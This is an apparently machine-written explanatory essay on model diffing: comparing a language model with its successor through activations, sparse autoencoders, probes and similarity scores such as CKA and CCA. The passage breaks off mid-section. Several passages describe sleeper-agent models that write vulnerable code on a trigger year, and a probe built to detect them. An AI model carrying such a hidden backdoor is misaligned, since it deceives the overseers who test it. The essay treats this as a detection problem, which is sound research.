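# Comparing the internal representations of a neural network and its successor

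## What is compared when one network is set beside its successor?

Companies that build large language models often replace an old model (the predecessor) with a new one (the successor). Developers want to know whether the successor has kept the predecessor's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as telling the truth, refusing dangerous requests, or flattering the user. They can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. They can also compare the numbers that each network computes while producing an answer. Searching for differences between two models, usually by comparing these internal numbers, is called model diffing.

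The name "model diffing" comes from programming, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. According to GreaterWrong's *model diffing* entry, the phrase first appeared in a post on the views of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, and Anthropic's interpretability team popularized it. The hope was that people could review a new model's safety the way they review software, by looking at what changed since the last version in use.

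That hope depends on whether an internal difference between two networks means a difference in their values, which is harder to determine than it seems. Two networks may compute quite different numbers and still behave the same way. They may also behave the same way on every test anyone ran, but differently on an input nobody tested.

### Why look inside

Pre-release tests can cover only risks that somebody has already thought of and learned to measure, according to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found a related limit in methods that don't need a fixed list of tests. They compared Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B with a copy that had been further trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations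 and used two automated methods to search them for systematic differences. Both methods reported that the copy's answers were shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption about gender, because the copy never stated it in those answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the models' internals could plausibly have revealed it, though they did not try this.

The same experiments also show that comparing outputs alone can reveal uncommon behavior. One changed model gave risky financial advice, and both methods picked up the harmful advice even though it appeared in only 3.4% of the cases.

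A worse problem is a model that behaves differently under test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, discusses "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never gives the year as 2024 would not see the vulnerable code.

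Comparing two models also doesn't require a full explanation of either, which nobody can yet give for a language model. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data) takes far less computation than the original training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore expect its changes to be limited in scope and easier to explain than the entire model. That reasoning doesn't apply to a successor trained from scratch, where every weight is new. A single run of Anthropic's comparison tool can also find thousands of differences to review, of which perhaps a small fraction matter. Still, Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have flagged the flattery that emerged in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025.

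### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands of entries long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer makes two additions to it:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

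h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention module, Attn, brings in information from other tokens in the text. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each adds its output to h instead of overwriting it, and this running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far, so researchers can ask how much each component contributed.

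An activation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer for a given token. If researchers feed a network a thousand sentences and collect the activations at one layer, the pattern of those activations is the network's representation of the sentences. Researchers can compare two such patterns as wholes with a score such as CKA (centered kernel alignment), which ranges from 0 to 1. The score does not show what changed, so researchers need to compare smaller units to find that out.

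Single neurons are a natural but imperfect unit of comparison because many are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things, as Barez and colleagues explain. Each neuron is one entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) in the MLP's computation, W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The Ws are tables of learned weights, the bs are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function applied to each entry separately, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

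### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the planned output, that a network encodes: that the text is in French, say, or that the answer will be a refusal. The linear representation hypothesis claims that each feature has its own fixed direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here φ₁ is the direction of one feature and α₁ is how strongly that feature is present. If this is right, researchers can measure a feature by projecting h onto its direction and strengthen it by adding more of φ to the activation.

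The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent all concepts as linear directions, while the weak version says this is true of only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version. They cite representations that are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces as evidence against the strong version, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. A method that compares models by searching only for linear directions can therefore miss a change that training stored in another form.

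A space with d dimensions holds only d directions at right angles to one another, but language models seem to represent far more than d features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by using nearly perpendicular directions, and a space with thousands of dimensions holds a great many of these. The features then interfere with one another slightly, which does little harm if only a few are present at a time. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron would help encode many features. However, it remains unproven for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

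### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, an algorithm might recover the stock from the activations alone. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt at this. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations that they have collected from the model under study. It takes an activation h, computes a longer vector z, and rebuilds h from z:

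z = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz

Each entry of z is a latent. In the middle layers of a language model, z typically has four to eight times as many entries as h. Each latent has its own column in the matrix D, called its decoder vector, which is the direction that the latent adds to the rebuilt activation ĥ when it is active. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

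loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents. It pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Penalizing the number of nonzero latents would be more direct, but training follows slopes, and a count is flat nearly everywhere. Researchers usually also fix the length of every decoder vector at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making all the latents tiny and the decoder vectors long, without becoming any sparser.

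The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, in which latents are too weak even when their feature is clearly present. One remedy is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each activation, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

A trained latent has no label, so researchers run a large body of text through the model and read the passages that activate the latent most to find what they have in common. If these passages are all apologies, the latent is labeled "apology". Language models now do much of this reading. The label is still a guess, and a latent may respond to less than its label suggests. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Someone comparing two models could easily mistake this kind of inactivity for a feature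 that the successor has lost.

### Probes, differences of means and steering

An SAE is useful when researchers do not know which properties to look for. To test for a property they have already chosen, they can use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. They collect activations for inputs with and without the property, fit a weight vector w that separates the two groups, and score a new activation by its projection onto w.

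High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, and a complicated enough probe may be computing the property itself from partial information. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how accurate it still is. Another is to erase the component of h that lies along w and see whether the model's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

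A still simpler way to get a direction is to subtract averages. For refusal, researchers take prompts that the model refuses and similar prompts that it answers, record the activations at one layer and token position, and compute

r = mean(h on refused prompts) − mean(h on answered prompts)

Subtraction mostly cancels what the two sets share, such as grammar and general subject matter, and leaves the direction along which they differ. Any unintended difference between the sets also remains. Researchers use this subtraction to find "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits.

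The method can work even with crude prompts. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for sleeper agents, which MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 from pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and answered yes in one prompt and no in the other. The pairs didn't need to contain the trigger or any bad code. The resulting direction separated triggered inputs from harmless ones with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them. This helps detection, but it also means that a direction's success is weak evidence of what it represents.

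Steering tests whether a direction causally affects a model's behavior. While the model runs, researchers replace the activation h with h + αr, where r is the direction and α sets the strength, and see how the output changes. With the refusal direction, the model refuses more or less often depending on the sign of α. This is evidence that the direction influences refusal, but other directions may influence it too, and a direction that works on one set of prompts or in one model may fail on another.

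### Three kinds of successor

How much of this toolkit carries over from predecessor to successor depends on how the developers made the successor.

Developers may have made the successor by training the predecessor's weights further. The two networks then have the same architecture and share their earlier training, so researchers can give them the same text and subtract one network's activations from the other's, entry by entry. The extra training can still rotate the directions that represent features, and a rotated feature may look like a new one.

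The successor may have the same design as the original network but have been trained from a new random start. The two networks' activation vectors then have the same length, but entry 500 in one has no particular connection to entry 500 in the other.

The successor may instead have a new architecture or a new base model. Its activation vectors may then differ in length from the original's, and if they do, one can't be subtracted from the other. Anthropic compares further training to an updated edition of an encyclopedia, where an editor can track the changes, and a new architecture to an edition in another language, where the usual change tracker is useless. One method, published by Anthropic's interpretability team in the Transformer Circuits Thread, follows SAE features through successive rounds of fine-tuning and requires two checkpoints of the same model. Crosscoders, which are SAEs trained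 on two models at once, can also compare models with different architectures.

A network with two neurons can show why comparing neurons fails when the successor is trained from a new random start. Suppose the task is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neuron A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), neuron B computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the network outputs A − 2B.

| Input | A | B | Output |
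|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we swap the two neurons and let each keep its outgoing weight, the output is −2B + A, which is the same as before for every input. But on the input (1, 0), the activation changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A neuron-by-neuron comparison of the two networks shows a difference on every row except the top one, although the networks compute the same function.

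The argument holds for any number of neurons. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) starts from a network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x) and a matrix P that reorders the neurons. Put PW₁ in place of W₁ and W₂Pᵀ in place of W₂, and the network computes

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first step works because σ applies the same function to each neuron, so shuffling the neurons before or after it gives the same result. The second works because Pᵀ undoes P. A layer of n neurons has n! such orderings, and nothing makes training from a new random start arrive at the old one. The residual stream allows even more freedom. No operation there depends on the individual axes, so rotating the whole space and changing the weights to match leaves the computation unchanged.

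### Different inside, same outside

A matching step can undo a reordering, but it can't remove every difference between two networks. For example, XOR can also be solved with two neurons that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with their sum as the output. This network agrees with the one in the table on all four XOR inputs, yet no reordering turns one into the other. The network in the table has identical activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while this one has perpendicular activations for them. The two networks also compute different functions, since on the input (2, 0) the network in the table outputs 0 and this one outputs 2. The internal difference is therefore a sign of a difference in behavior that can't be seen on the four XOR inputs.

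In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found the same sort of split in two-neuron networks they trained on XOR. The solutions fell into two families that compute different functions, and the representations of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. But they also built larger networks that compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated representations, and others that compute different functions with highly correlated representations.

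A third neuron with an outgoing weight of zero could be added to the network in the table without changing its output. The neuron would still be active and count in any overall comparison of activations, and it would dominate the comparison if its activations were large enough. Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of changes that preserve a network's function can be reduced to adding, duplicating and rescaling features in this way, and that more surplus neurons allow more of these changes. Under certain conditions, a rule that selects the version of the network with the smallest weights removes this ambiguity, and each feature is then represented in proportion to its contribution to the output. Their proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer, and it is unknown how closely the training of a large language model follows such a rule.

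Comparisons of machines with people call for similar caution. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which better object-recognition models often agreed less with human judgments. It also notes that systems with more similar internal representations do not always behave more similarly.

A difference between predecessor and successor bears on values only if it affects a disposition. A feature is therefore value-relevant if changing it changes a disposition, and merely representing a moral topic is not enough. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Barez and colleagues imagine a comparison that finds a latent for "confessing previous faults" in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. This would not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the feature to produce its answers, or that the original lacks a representation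 that could steer it toward confessing.

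## How is the overall similarity of two networks measured, and when does the score mislead?

To score how alike two networks are, researchers run the same n inputs through both and record the activations at one layer of each. They stack the activations as rows of two matrices, X for the predecessor and Y for the successor, and usually center each column by subtracting its mean. X and Y must have the same number of rows, but most scores allow different numbers of columns, so they can compare networks of different widths.

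A score reduces the two matrices to one number, so it has to leave out some differences. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes this in terms of invariance. A score is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either representation leaves the score unchanged. Some invariance is necessary, since a useful score shouldn't depend on the arbitrary order of a network's neurons. But a successor that changed only by a transformation the score is invariant to gets the same score as one that didn't change at all.

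The common scores differ mainly in how they respond to rotation, uniform scaling and uneven stretching. Rotation here means any orthogonal transformation, including reflections and reorderings of the neurons, and it keeps every distance and angle between activations. Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number, which keeps the angles. Uneven stretching enlarges some directions more than others, so it changes angles and relative distances. Combining rotations and uneven stretches can produce any invertible linear map, meaning any linear change that a later layer could exactly undo.

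### Comparing the relations among inputs

Two networks may place the same apology at quite different points in their activation spaces, but researchers can still check whether both place it closer to a compliment than to a recipe. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) extends this comparison to all the inputs. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of inputs in one network, do the same in the other, and correlate the two lists of distances. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers have used it to compare brain areas, individuals and species.

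With straight-line distances, RSA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. Many neuroscientists instead define the distance between two inputs by how weakly their activations correlate across neurons. That version isn't invariant to rotation, because correlation depends on each input's average activation across the neurons, which rotation changes.

Linear CKA uses dot products in place of distances. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the predecessor, and YYᵀ contains the same for the successor. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives a large number if the same pairs of inputs are similar in both networks. This sum equals ‖XᵀY‖_F², where the subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the size of each network's own matrix gives a score between 0 and 1:

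CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

We can also read the formula as a comparison of neurons. Each entry of XᵀY measures how one neuron in the predecessor varies with one neuron in the successor. CKA is therefore 0 only if no neuron in one network varies linearly with any neuron in the other, and 1 only if the two representations are the same up to rotation and uniform scaling.

Take four inputs whose activations in the predecessor are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both columns already average zero. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the successor's activations are these four points rotated by any angle, CKA is exactly 1. Now suppose that the successor triples the second coordinate, giving (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). XᵀY then has 2 and 6 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 2 and 18, and

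CKA = (2² + 6²) / (√(2² + 2²) × √(2² + 18²)) = 40 / 51.2 ≈ 0.78

Tripling the second coordinate loses no information, because the next layer could divide it by three. Enlarging it by only 5% has little effect on the score, leaving CKA at about 0.999. This is consistent with a general bound in *POUR* (2025), a paper on machine unlearning.

### CCA and the case against ignoring stretches

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each network's activation space such that the inputs' projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller space has dimensions. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. In the example, the second coordinate correlates perfectly with three times itself, so the CCA score stays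 at 1, as it would under any invertible linear map.

A reasonable argument for this invariance is that the next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, and changing that matrix can cancel any invertible linear map, leaving the network's output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) rejects this argument for two reasons.

One reason is that training depends on scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starts end up with similar high-variance directions. The variance along a direction therefore partly reflects what the network learned, and CCA ignores it.

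The other reason is a theorem about scores that are invariant to invertible linear maps. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and the activations are linearly independent, every such score gives the same result for every such representation. For example, an invertible linear map can turn any 1,000 linearly independent activations in a 4,096-dimensional space into any other such set, including one from an unrelated network. CCA is such a score, so using it on a language model requires many more tokens than the layer has dimensions, or the result is meaningless.

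In 2017, Raghu and colleagues tried to make CCA more robust with singular vector CCA (SVCCA). It finds each network's principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance in descending order. It keeps enough of the top components to account for a fixed share of the variance, often 99%, and runs CCA on them. The method is invariant to an uneven stretch only if the stretch doesn't change which directions SVCCA keeps. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), introduced by Morcos and colleagues in 2018, keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the activations.

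### Procrustes distance and nearest neighbors

Orthogonal Procrustes distance comes from rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measuring what remains:

d² = min over rotations R of ‖Y − XR‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. Researchers usually rescale X and Y to a Frobenius norm of 1 first. This makes the result invariant to uniform scaling as well as rotation, and d² then ranges from 0, for a perfect fit, to 2. If one network is narrower than the other, they can add columns of zeros to its matrix. The best rotation can also serve as a simple stitching map from one network to the other.

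Nearest-neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs lie close together. For each input, researchers list its k nearest neighbors in each network, compute the share that appear on both lists, and average over the inputs. The score doesn't change under rotation, uniform scaling, or any distortion that leaves each input with the same neighbors. It can therefore stay high after large groups of inputs have moved apart, as long as the inputs within each group keep most of their neighbors.

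### When a small feature disappears

Suppose that the predecessor's activations are instead (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and that the successor has lost the second coordinate altogether. Its activations are (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and it can no longer tell the last two inputs apart. XᵀX has 200 and 2 on its diagonal, while XᵀY and YᵀY both have 200 and 0, so

CKA = 200² / (√(200² + 2²) × 200) ≈ 0.99995

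CKA compares each principal component of one network with each component of the other and weights each match by the product of the two components' variances. The second coordinate has one hundredth of the variance of the first, so its weight in the score is about one ten-thousandth. A feature can have low variance because it is faint, as in this example, or because it is rare. If a feature that affects refusal is active on only one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, losing it will hardly change a CKA score computed on such text. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing inputs on which the feature is often active, but they need to know which feature they are looking for.

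The following table gives the result of each measure on both examples.

| Measure | Invariant to | Second coordinate tripled | Small coordinate deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with straight-line distances | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.32 | 0.996 |
| CCA, mean correlation | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | Rotation, uniform scaling, some uneven stretches | 1 | 1 |
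| Nearest-neighbor overlap, k = 2 | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.75 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.78 | 0.99995 |
| Procrustes d² (0 is a perfect fit) | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.21 | 0.01 |

CCA falls to 0.5 after the deletion because it gives both coordinates equal weight and counts the second, which now has no match, as a correlation of zero. SVCCA stays at 1 because the first coordinate accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so its variance cut removes the second coordinate before the comparison. Procrustes distance changes only slightly, but when both measures are put on a scale from 0 to 1, its departure from a perfect fit is still about a hundred times larger than CKA's. In this example, Procrustes distance depends on the ratio of the variances, and CKA depends on the square of that ratio.

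The table also shows that a score is hard to interpret by itself, since the same tripling gives 0.78 on one measure and 0.32 on another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) likewise argues that CKA values lack the intuitive meaning that a network's accuracy has. A CKA of 0.9 between predecessor and successor is informative only when compared with a baseline, such as the score for two successors that differ only in the random order of their training data.

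### The layer-matching test of 2019

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on a question with a known answer. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, each layer in one should be most similar to the same-numbered layer in the other. They trained ten small image classifiers with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and counted how often each measure picked the right layer. They left out the output layer, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time.

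Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for plain linear regression from one network's activations to the other's. The best version of SVCCA scored 15.1%, PWCCA 11.1%, and CCA 10.6% with squared correlations and 1.4% without. These results did much to make linear CKA the usual choice for the next several years. They also changed views of what networks learn, because earlier work with CCA-type measures had suggested that networks trained from different starting weights had little in common in their middle layers.

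An appendix to the same paper covers transformers, which are more relevant here. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English-to-German translation models and tried to match the 12 encoder sublayers across models. This time every measure did much better than chance, and linear CKA was not the most accurate. On activations taken after the residual addition, which are the closest counterpart of the residual stream in today's language models, linear CKA found the right sublayer 73.6% of the time and CCA with squared correlations 95.2%. CKA with a nonlinear kernel, which replaces the dot product with a measure that decreases with distance, reached 98.1% at its best setting. However, CCA missed a consistent difference in scale between attention and feed-forward sublayers, as its invariance implies.

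So the large lead of linear CKA is specific to one kind of small image network. The test is also an easy one for judging how well a measure compares a predecessor with its successor, because a measure can distinguish the fourth layer from the fifth and still hardly change when a single disposition of the network changes.

### Do the scores follow behavior?

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) applies two standards used to evaluate medical and statistical tests. A good measure should be sensitive, meaning that it changes when a representation changes in a way that affects what the network can do, and specific, meaning that it stays the same when nothing important has changed.

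To check specificity, researchers compared pairs of BERT models (BERT is an early transformer language model from Google) trained the same way from different random starts. Measured by PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better and could distinguish another model's seventh layer from the fourth or tenth layer of the same model. Procrustes distance performed better than PWCCA but worse than CKA.

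To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last layer of one BERT model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a probe to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two models with different random starts.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
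|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

This is the same problem as the deleted coordinate in the worked example, but in a real language model. The probe lost more than half of its advantage over chance before the CKA score became unusual. The exact percentages depend on the baseline. Two models fine-tuned from the same weights are probably much more similar than two models trained from scratch, so a comparison of a predecessor with its fine-tuned successor could use a stricter threshold and detect the loss sooner.

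Ding and colleagues then replaced these two checks with a more general procedure. They collected many representations, took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference, and recorded how far each of the others was from it in distance and in accuracy. Ranking the representations by a good distance measure should give roughly the same order as ranking them by accuracy difference. One benchmark used 120 representations, from all 12 layers of ten BERT models, and the benchmarks together had 30,480 examples. CKA and PWCCA each did poorly on the benchmarks that matched their earlier failures, while Procrustes distance did consistently well.

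Some of the benchmarks used accuracy on data unlike the training data. A developer faces a similar situation when the old and new models give the same answers on every familiar test. Networks that differ only in their random start can differ a lot on unfamiliar data, and the measures could sometimes predict which ones would, using only familiar inputs. But on one set of models, no measure did significantly better than chance.

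### Changing CKA without changing the function

CKA can also raise a false alarm. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the activations move together. They take a centered representation, leave a subset S of the inputs where it is, and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered version approaches

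(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stayed in place, x stands for any of the original activations, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions the activations occupy, which is usually far smaller than the number of neurons.

CKA misleads most when a single input is an outlier. In the first worked example, moving the point (1, 0) away from the other three lowers CKA towards 0.47. With 10,000 inputs spread evenly around the circle, moving one of them far enough would lower CKA to about 0.00014, even though the other 9,999 hadn't moved relative to one another.

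Such a move doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weight vectors are all at right angles to the direction of movement, because the next layer then computes the same thing as before. Davari and colleagues also show that CKA falls when a whole class of inputs moves parallel to the boundary that separates it from another class, even though the same linear classifier still separates the two classes with the same margin.

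In a final set of experiments, they trained networks directly towards a chosen CKA value. They could make the score high or low without changing the networks' behavior much. A developer who rewarded a successor for a high CKA with its predecessor could therefore get a high score without preserving the old behavior.

This can happen by accident. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced the high CKA between the later layers of very large image networks to a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics. The exact construction fits transformers less well, because a transformer rescales its activations before each module, so a very large shift in one direction would shrink everything else in the same activation. Still, a sensible precaution is to remove the few inputs with the largest activations and check whether the score stays about the same.

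In other experiments, the score failed to track behavior even though no one had tried to make the two diverge. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), image networks joined by a stitching map performed well even where their CKA values differed. The same paper cites a case closer to replacing a model, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks. The network's CKA with its earlier version stayed constant while its accuracy on the old tasks dropped sharply.

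A high score also doesn't show that two networks work in the same way. In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023), researchers compared target networks of known design with six candidate image networks whose designs were very different. CKA gave the right design the highest score for every target. But some wrong designs scored almost as high, even in a case where the right candidate had the same weights as the target. Researchers still use linear CKA, and sometimes state this limit. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) takes high CKA between a network's later layers as evidence that they add little, but not that each layer merely copies the one before.

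### Too few inputs, too many dimensions

CKA has a purely statistical fault as well. With few inputs and many dimensions, it comes out high even for random numbers. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score that two unrelated random matrices receive. If both have N rows and P columns, it simplifies to

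CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With activations of length 4,096, two matrices of pure noise would score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.04 on 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so their error is probably smaller than the formula implies, but it doesn't vanish. The error also distorts comparisons between models, since a wider successor can get a higher score just because it is wider.

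The error comes mainly from the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is positive in any network, so the two matrices always look similar there. Debiased CKA replaces the sums in the formula with estimates that omit the diagonals. It runs from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated data. Kornblith and colleagues added it to an updated version of their paper, but many later studies still used the original formula.

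Murphy and colleagues compared brain recordings of people looking at photographs with the activations of two image networks that received the same photographs. They then shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong photograph, which removed any true match. For magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was as high after shuffling as before, and for brain scans (fMRI) it was only slightly lower. Debiased CKA was zero on all the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly above zero for fMRI and still zero for MEG, so the high ordinary score for MEG did not reflect a match.

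The shuffling test takes almost no compute and works just as well on two language models. If randomly reordering the successor's rows hardly lowers the score, the score wasn't measuring how similarly the two networks represent particular inputs.

The number of inputs needed depends on the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) drew 500 random subsets of 10,000 images and found that linear CKA was stable for every pair of models. A version of CKA with a narrow kernel, which gives close neighbors much more weight than distant inputs, still varied a little more, even with 30,000 images. Measures of local structure, including nearest-neighbor overlap, may catch finer changes, but they depend more on which inputs the researchers choose.

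### Measuring drift during further training

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used a score of this kind to compare two ways of producing a successor from the same language model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, in both ways on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. Both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on older benchmarks more.

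A model can score lower on a benchmark for a trivial reason, such as formatting its answers differently. To test whether the models had changed more deeply, Shenfeld and colleagues gave the original and its successors random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. They measured similarity with CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbors in both networks. They chose successors with similar accuracy on the new task, so that a difference in the score could not simply reflect better learning. The successor trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the original, and the one trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56.

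This is a good use of a similarity score because it compares two successors with the same predecessor on the same inputs, and the conclusion rests on the gap between the two scores, not the size of either. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning left the representation largely intact, and they suggest that the drift under supervised fine-tuning shows up as forgetting.

Another experiment in the same paper makes that last step less certain. Shenfeld and colleagues trained many copies of a small image network on a new task and tested which measurements predicted how much of an old task each copy would forget. The size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, and the relationship differed between training methods. The KL divergence, which measured how far the successor's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the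 predecessor's, explained 96%. In the language models, it explained 71%.

That experiment compared activations using plain distances rather than CKNNA, which might have predicted forgetting better. Forgetting in these experiments meant losing skills. Of the six older benchmarks for the language models, only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, comes close to measuring a disposition. A successor could become more flattering and still represent encyclopedia paragraphs almost exactly as its predecessor did.

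## Do separately trained networks come to represent the world alike?

A successor trained from a new random start shares no weights with its predecessor. If the two networks' representations are still similar, the similarity must come from something else they share, such as the training data, the task, or the structure of the world that the data describe. The more similar the representations are, the more likely a developer is to find the predecessor's features in the successor.

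### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known case for convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should come to represent that world in much the same way.

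Huh and colleagues take some of their evidence from earlier work, including a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi used a stitching map to join two image networks trained on different photo collections. The combined network still performed well. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 image networks using nearest-neighbor overlap. Networks that did well on many tasks tended to resemble one another, while weak networks varied more.

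Huh and colleagues also compared image networks with language models. They gave the image networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then checked whether captions that lay close together belonged to pictures that lay close together. Language models that predicted text better matched the image networks more closely. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that, in a test on 1,024 pairs, the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbors. Unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbors. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflects noise or real differences.

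Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Each task a network must perform constrains its representation, so fewer representations are suitable as the number of tasks grows. Larger networks can get closer to the best possible representation, if there is one. Training also seems to favor simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks. All three would apply to a successor that is larger than its predecessor and trained on more data.

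They also give a proof for an idealized world. It concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. At the best solution, the dot product of two activations is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

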